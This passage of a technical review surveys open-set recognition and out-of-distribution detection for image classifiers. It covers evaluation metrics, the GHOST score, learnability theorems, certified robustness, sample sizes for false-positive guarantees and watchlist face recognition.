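Bisgin and colleagues, from Günther's group, "vigorously discourage" using AUROC for open-set recognition because it ignores class labels and averages over all thresholds, while a deployed system uses one. In their experiments, the maximum logit had the highest AUROC in every protocol, which would seem to confirm Vaze and colleagues, but Bisgin and colleagues argue that the CCR at strict thresholds shows otherwise.

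AUROC and CCR at a low FPR disagree most sharply in Protocol 2. The Entropic Open-Set network with the maximum logit had an AUROC of 82.9% on unknowns, against 75.9% for the plain network with OpenMax, but at an FPR of 0.001 its CCR was 0.015, against 0.083. This is weak evidence, because Protocol 2 has 2,750 unknown test images, so an FPR of 0.001 allows about three mistakes and a few odd photographs can decide the result. The Entropic Open-Set network had the higher CCR at an FPR of 0.01 (0.27 against 0.17) and at 0.1 (0.50 against 0.42).

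Günther's group is right that choosing by AUROC can lead someone who needs a strict threshold to the wrong method, and protocol 1 shows this more clearly. With the Entropic Open-Set network, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 97.9% and OpenMax 95.4%, but at an FPR of 0.01 OpenMax had a CCR of 0.59 and the maximum logit only 0.50. That threshold lets through about 83 of the 8,300 unknowns, so a few images can't explain the difference. At an FPR of 0.1 the two methods were level. But this example compares two scores on the same network, so it is little evidence for training with negatives. In protocol 2, when both networks used the maximum logit, the plain network did better than the Entropic Open-Set network on CCR too.

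Vaze and colleagues reported the Open-Set Classification Rate (OSCR) alongside the AUROC, but as a single number. Bisgin and colleagues assume this number is the area under the OSCR curve, and object that these areas can't be compared when some curves stop before reaching low false positive rates.

### GHOST and the classes an average hides

Palechor and colleagues pointed out that the CCR has its own weakness, because it averages over the known classes. If two classes are equally large, a system that correctly accepts 90% of one and 30% of the other has the same CCR as a system that correctly accepts 60% of both. Most systems apply one threshold to all classes, so a stricter threshold mainly reduces correct acceptances in classes whose images tend to get low scores.

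Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *GHOST*, measured this effect and proposed a score meant to reduce it. Günther and Boult are among the authors. GHOST, short for Gaussian Hypothesis Open-Set Technique, needs no negatives and no retraining. It assumes that for images of a given class, each deep feature roughly follows a bell curve, and works as follows:

1. For each known class k, take the training images that the network classifies correctly. Compute the mean μ_k,d and standard deviation σ_k,d of each feature d.
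2. For a new image x, find the class k with the largest logit, l_k.
3. Add up how far the image's features lie from that class's means, in standard deviations: s(x) = Σ_d |F_d(x) − μ_k,d| / σ_k,d.
4. Divide the logit by this sum, γ(x) = l_k / s(x), and reject the image if γ(x) is below the threshold.

Suppose a class has two features with means of 10 and 2 and standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An image with features (11, 2.25) has s = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and one with features (4, 4) has s = 3 + 4 = 7. If both have a maximum logit of 12, that logit can't be used to distinguish them, but their GHOST scores are 12/1 = 12 and 12/7 ≈ 1.7. Because each class has its own standard deviations, GHOST allows more variation in classes whose training images vary more.

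Rabinowitz and colleagues tested GHOST on large networks trained on all thousand ImageNet classes. The table gives results for MAE-H, a vision transformer. "Spread" is the standard deviation of the CCR across classes divided by the mean CCR, at an FPR of 0.1, so a lower value means more equal treatment of the classes. NINCO is a set of photographs chosen to contain no ImageNet objects, and OpenImage-O comes from a public image database.

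| Unknowns | AUROC: GHOST | AUROC: MSP | AUROC: max. logit | Spread: GHOST | Spread: MSP | Spread: max. logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, easy | 84% | 80% | 75% | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| ImageNet, hard | 81% | 75% | 71% | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| NINCO | 91% | 83% | 79% | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| OpenImage-O | 95% | 87% | 82% | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.52 |

GHOST had the highest AUROC and the smallest spread on all four. As the threshold tightened, MSP's CCR fell much faster for the tenth of classes with the lowest ordinary accuracy than for the tenth with the highest, while GHOST's fell by similar amounts for both. MSP also beat the maximum logit throughout. Vaze and colleagues recommend the maximum logit over MSP, so neither of these simple scores is reliably better.

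The absolute error rates are still high. To keep 95% of its ordinary accuracy, MAE-H with GHOST accepts 53% of the hard ImageNet unknowns, compared with 64% for MSP. GHOST also did noticeably worse on DenseNet-121, an older and less accurate network. A statistical test rejected the bell curve for 8% of that network's feature distributions, against about 3% for the two main networks. Rabinowitz and colleagues advise users to run that test before adopting GHOST. They worked with ready-made classifiers, so it is still unknown whether GHOST would gain from training with negatives.

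### Object detectors and vision-language models

Early work on object detectors, which locate and name the objects in a picture, showed the risk of relying on a background class. In *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*, Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020) ran the detector Faster R-CNN on pictures of elephants and other objects outside its 20 known classes. Although the detector had trained with a background class on many image regions, it mislabelled unknown objects as a cow with a score of 0.96 and a horse with a score of 0.93.

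Newer vision-language models can still fail to reject unknown classes, even though they train on huge numbers of captioned images. To classify a picture, such a model compares it with a list of text labels from the user and picks the closest match. In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) found that this list leads the models to often assign a listed label to an object that is not on it. Adding more and more labels made both ordinary classification and the rejection of unknowns worse.

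Pretraining also makes it harder to define which classes are unknown, since a class missing from the user's list may be common in the training data. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains OOD?*, therefore tested which concepts the models can recognise at all. They collected 30,752 images of 553 concepts, including recent inventions, fictional objects and culturally specific items. They counted a concept as recognised if the model's similarity score for the image and its label exceeded a threshold, which they set for each model so that about 5% of ordinary background images would exceed it for at least one concept.

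None of the 37 models recognised 80% of the images, or 60% of a harder subset. The average on the full set fell from 74.6% for models released in 2024 to 72.5% for those released in 2025. The benchmark measures recognition, so it can't show how often a model would reject something it does not recognise, but the results do show that models still encounter unknown classes despite large-scale pretraining.

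In insect monitoring, a network may have to reject a species new to science that looks much like a familiar one. *Open-Insect* (Chen, Lang and colleagues, 2025) compared 38 open-set methods on this task, including some that train on auxiliary species. As in protocol 3, simple scores on an ordinary classifier were a strong baseline, but auxiliary data helped in regions with few training images.

*CUBE* (2026) reports that it outperforms earlier methods on the Central American part of that benchmark by using each auxiliary species to learn the boundaries of the few known species it is easily confused with. The Entropic Open-Set loss and Outlier Exposure instead use the same uniform target for every negative.

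## What can be guaranteed when a deployed system meets unknown inputs?

Training with negatives protects a deployed system only if what the network learns about the negatives carries over to classes it has never seen. Dhamija and colleagues wrote this assumption down when they criticised the background class. If P(U | x) is the probability that x comes from outside the known classes, developers who use a background class assume that:

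if P(U | x) ≈ 1 for every training negative x, then P(U | z) > P(c | z) for every unknown z and every known class c

Dhamija and colleagues thought this was true of most academic datasets only because of how people construct them. In the real world, the inputs to reject vary almost infinitely, so the assumption may fail. Their own losses rely on a similar assumption, that the softmax values of unknowns will also fall below the threshold. Their two theorems apply only to training negatives, and in the ImageNet tests the networks rejected negatives better than unknowns.

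No useful classifier can be guaranteed to reject every possible unknown class. It has to accept some inputs that differ from its training images, because no two handwritten digits are identical. If an unknown class lies inside the region of inputs it accepts, the classifier accepts all of that class. Suppose a digit classifier accepts a mark shaped like a 7 with a bar through its stem, although no 7 in the training data had one. Accepting the mark is correct if it is a 7 and wrong if it is a letter from an unfamiliar script, but the training data could be the same in both cases. Training on more negative examples can shrink the accepted region, but only a system that rejects everything has no accepted region. Any guarantee for a useful classifier therefore needs an assumption about which unknowns will turn up.

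### When detection is learnable

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, worked out which assumptions are enough. In their setting, a learner sees labelled examples of the known classes and no outliers. It then has to handle a mixture in which a share α of the inputs is out-of-distribution. Its risk, or average error, is

R = (1 − α) · R_in + α · R_out

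where R_in is the error on known classes and R_out the error on out-of-distribution inputs. Detection is learnable for a set of situations if one algorithm, given more and more examples, approaches the lowest risk its type of model can achieve in every one of them.

If every combination of known and out-of-distribution data is possible, detection is not learnable for any type of model that can separate the two in more than one way, because the two can overlap. Suppose the known data are handwritten digits, and some zeros look exactly like some letter O's. Accepting these images is best when almost none of the inputs in deployment are letters, and rejecting them is best when almost all are, but the learner can't work out the proportion from digits alone.

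Ruling out overlap isn't enough. Fang and colleagues proved that detection is still not learnable under three conditions:

- The type of model has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that such models can divide into two groups in every possible way.
- For every input, at least one model of this type rejects it.
- There is no limit to how many inputs a model can accept.

Standard neural networks generally have a finite VC dimension. In ordinary supervised learning this is normally an advantage, because it means enough data will produce a good classifier.

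The positive results need stronger assumptions. When known and unknown inputs don't overlap, a large enough fully connected network can learn detection if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but that helps little in practice. There are 256^784, or about 10^1888, possible 28-by-28 images with 256 shades of grey. A learner that accepted only images it had already seen would eventually see nearly all the images from the known classes, but in the worst case it would need a number of examples comparable to the number of possible images.

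A more practical condition is that out-of-distribution inputs lie at least some distance τ from all known inputs, within a bounded space. Fang and colleagues connect this to "far" detection tasks, such as telling digits from photographs, where a nearest-neighbour detector can succeed. They call it an open question when "near" detection is feasible. Their examples of near tasks include CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the pair on which Outlier Exposure gained almost nothing.

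In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) found these results too pessimistic and distinguished two kinds of learnability. With *uniform* learnability, a developer can calculate in advance how many examples will be enough in every situation under consideration. With *non-uniform* learnability, the algorithm eventually stops with a good detector, but the number of examples it needs depends on the situation and has no fixed limit.

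| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Known and out-of-distribution inputs do not overlap | No | No |
| They lie more than a given distance τ apart | Yes | If the known inputs fit in a region of given size |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities changes smoothly | Yes | If the known inputs fit in a region of given size |
| No overlap, and the known inputs form a convex region (one without dents or holes) | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
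| As above, and the known inputs have a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

The learner for the second row accepts everything within τ of a training example. If the assumption is true, its false positive rate (FPR) is zero from the start, and more examples only increase the share of known inputs it accepts. This guarantee therefore comes from the assumption rather than the data, and it no longer holds if some letter O lies closer than τ to a digit 0. The smoothness condition in the third row allows some near detection, because a smooth density can't have much probability right beside the known inputs.

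The result in the first row disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension might be enough if the model type includes a perfect detector. In Garov and Chaudhuri's counterexample, each possible detector accepts every point between 0 and 1 except one. The VC dimension is only 1, but a learner can't tell from samples of known inputs which of the unseen points to reject. Garov and Chaudhuri also showed that, without further assumptions, no learning rule can guarantee an expected risk below α(1 − α). With α = 0.1, this limit is 0.09, compared with a detection risk of 0.10 for a system that accepts everything.

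Their no-free-lunch theorem concerns situations where arbitrarily large sets of inputs can be divided into known and out-of-distribution in every possible way. If the distributions can also put any weight on the inputs within each part, no sample size chosen in advance is enough.

Both papers leave out training with negative examples. If these came from the same distribution as the later unknowns, detection would become ordinary classification with one extra class, and standard learning theory would apply. When the unknowns come from a different distribution, training with negatives leaves the same ambiguity as in the example of the barred 7.

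### Confidence far from the data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that ReLU networks, a very common type, can be highly confident on inputs very unlike the training data, which makes those inputs hard to reject. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A straight line away from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. As the input moves farther along that line, one logit almost always grows faster than the rest, so its softmax value approaches 1.

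Suppose the input is a single number z and the logits in the outermost region are 2z + 1 and z + 3. At z = 5 the logits are 11 and 8, and the larger softmax value is 0.95. At z = 12 they are 25 and 15, and the larger softmax value is 0.99995.

A threshold on the softmax score can't catch unknown inputs that lie far from the training data and get very high scores. A threshold on feature magnitude can't catch them either, because the logits are linear functions of the deep features, so differences between logits can grow without limit only if the features do too. The Objectosphere loss makes feature magnitudes small for the negatives used in training, but it doesn't change how the network behaves far from the training data.

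The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. Hein and colleagues trained their networks to give low confidence on noise images, including the highest-confidence variant they could find near each one. This reduced overconfidence in their tests but did not guarantee low confidence on other unknown inputs.

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, obtained a proof by changing the classifier. They added two density models, one for known inputs and one for outliers, and combined them with the network's softmax value S_c(x):

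P(c | x) = [S_c(x) · p(x | in) + (λ/C) · p(x | out)] / [p(x | in) + λ · p(x | out)]

Here C is the number of classes and λ is the assumed ratio of outliers to known inputs. With ten classes, λ = 1, a softmax value of 0.99 and an outlier density 100 times the density of known inputs, the confidence is about 0.11. The outlier model uses wider bell curves, so far from the data its density is much higher than that of the known inputs, and the confidence provably approaches 1/C. Meinke and Hein could also calculate an upper limit on the confidence within a ball around a given input. But these density models are too crude to give useful limits for images that resemble the known classes.

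### Certificates against crafted inputs

Somebody may also alter an input to fool the detector. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) introduced a method that limits how far small alterations can raise the network's confidence. The method replaces each pixel value with an interval and calculates the range of possible outputs layer by layer. If a unit computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Training then lowers the upper limit on confidence for inputs close to outliers. The method separated letters from digits very well without any letters in training, but it works only with fairly shallow networks, which limits accuracy on harder tasks.

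Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoided this loss of accuracy with a second, smaller network. It estimates the probability d(x) that an input is in-distribution, and only this network needs interval calculations. The combined confidence can't exceed

1/C + (1 − 1/C) · (highest possible d near x)

With ten classes and a highest possible d of 0.2, the limit is 0.28, however confident the main classifier is. Meinke and colleagues tested the method, ProoD, with nine groups of animals as known classes and let an attacker change each pixel by up to 1% of its range:

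| Unknowns | Method | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, under attack | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | Outlier Exposure | 96.9% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Flowers | ProoD | 96.9% | 58.0% | 57.5% |
| Aircraft | Outlier Exposure | 99.7% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Aircraft | ProoD | 99.8% | 67.9% | 67.4% |

Outlier Exposure thus offers almost no protection against an attacker, even on unknowns that it otherwise detects nearly perfectly. ProoD does give a guarantee, but a weak one, since random guessing would score 50%. Neither ProoD nor any other method at the time could guarantee a useful limit on the FPR under attack. The certificates also cover only small changes to an input, and don't show that the detector will reject a new class.

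### How many unknowns a test needs

A developer can get a more useful guarantee by testing on unknowns drawn independently from the same distribution as those the system will meet in deployment. If the true FPR is p, the probability that the system accepts none of n unknowns is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n when the system accepts none. To show that the FPR is at most 1 in 10,000, a developer therefore needs about 30,000 unknowns and no false acceptances.

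The 2018 experiments fell well short of this. Dhamija and colleagues reported that the Objectosphere network correctly accepted 73.5% of digits at an FPR of 0.0001 on Devanagari characters, or about one false acceptance in 10,032 images. They chose the threshold on those same images, so the result doesn't strictly limit the FPR on new ones. Even with a threshold fixed beforehand, one false acceptance would give an upper limit on the true FPR of about 0.0005, nearly five times the reported rate. A developer should choose the threshold on one sample and measure the FPR on another.

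The formula also fails if the samples depend on one another. Thirty thousand video frames of 300 people provide much less evidence than pictures of 30,000 people.

Collecting confirmed unknowns can be hard, because someone has to check that each one is outside the known classes. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018) showed in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* how to do without them. Their method needs a clean set of known examples, an unlabelled set from deployment that contains a share α of unknowns, and an upper limit on α. Their example is a survey of freshwater insects, where scientists may have a good idea of how many specimens belong to new species.

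The method starts with any detector that gives higher scores to stranger inputs. For a threshold t, let F_0(t) be the share of clean examples that score at or below t, and F_m(t) the share of the mixed set. The share of unknowns at or below t is then

F_a(t) = [F_m(t) − (1 − α) · F_0(t)] / α

Suppose α = 0.2 and, at some threshold, F_0 = 0.85 and F_m = 0.69. Then F_a = (0.69 − 0.68)/0.2 = 0.05. At this threshold, the system misses 5% of unknowns and wrongly flags 15% of known inputs. A poor detector produces more false alarms, but the limit on missed unknowns still holds.

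The cost is data, especially when unknowns are rare. Under Liu and colleagues' theorem, a developer who wants 95% certainty of catching at least 90% of unknowns, and aims for 95% to leave a margin, needs roughly these numbers of examples in each set:

| Share of unknowns (α) | Examples needed in each set |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7,900 |
| 10% | 315,000 |
| 1% | 35 million |

In experiments, much smaller sets than the theorem requires often sufficed. Overestimating α is safe but can greatly increase false alarms. When Liu and colleagues overestimated it by at most one percentage point, the false-alarm rate rose by 1 to 34 points, depending on the dataset.

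The guarantee still holds if unknowns become more or less frequent, but not if the kinds of unknowns change. Liu and colleagues say that it is unsuitable when an adversary chooses the inputs. Their method provides the kind of statistical assurance that Amodei and colleagues had asked for if future unknowns resemble those already in the mixed set.

### A camera with a watchlist

Face recognition against a watchlist is a favourable case for such guarantees, because the operator can collect many images of unknown passers-by. It also needs an extremely low false positive rate (FPR). If 100,000 people pass in a day, an FPR of 0.001 produces about 100 false matches. If ten people on the list also pass and the system recognises nine, only 9 of its roughly 109 alerts are correct.

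*Watchlist Adaptation* (Günther, Dhamija and Boult, 2020) applied the Objectosphere loss to this problem. Watchlists change often and training is expensive, so operators usually just compare the features that a pretrained network computes for each face. On stills from real surveillance cameras, the Objectosphere network reduced the feature magnitude both for unknown people and for background regions that a face detector had mistaken for faces. Günther and colleagues then compared faces with a similarity function designed for these features, which worked much better than the network's own predictions. They attribute their large improvement over a standard face network to rejecting the non-faces, so the improvement is weak evidence that the method keeps passers-by from being mistaken for someone on the list.

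Police figures show that much lower error rates are possible. According to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, London's Metropolitan Police reported a false-alert rate of 0.0003% from more than three million faces. At that rate, scanning 100,000 passers-by a day would produce about one false match every three days. According to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*, Sussex Police scanned 180,000 faces and had 61 alerts, all correct. If the scans were independent and the police would have noticed any mistake, the 95% upper limit on the false-positive rate is about 1 in 60,000.

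An average over all passers-by can hide differences between groups. Eight out of ten false alerts in London involved Black people. The police called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. But while having so few errors makes the average look good, it also makes a large difference between groups hard to rule out. To set an upper limit of 3/n for each group, the operator needs n people from that group.

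### What rejection leaves open

A limit on the false positive rate (FPR) doesn't cover covariate shift, so a watchlist camera that never flags an innocent person may still miss more wanted people in fog. The limit may also stop holding if a new camera or a change in the weather alters strangers' scores. And it applies only to people who happen to walk past, so it doesn't cover someone who alters their appearance to trigger or avoid a match.

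The right response to a rejection depends on the application. Hein and colleagues suggest that a car could use other sensors. In watchlist screening, a rejected person walks on, so the human check belongs after an acceptance, when an officer can compare the faces before acting. In the insect survey, a scientist examines every rejected specimen. With a false-alarm rate of 15%, the scientist would examine 1,500 out of 10,000 known insects unnecessarily, in addition to the new species.
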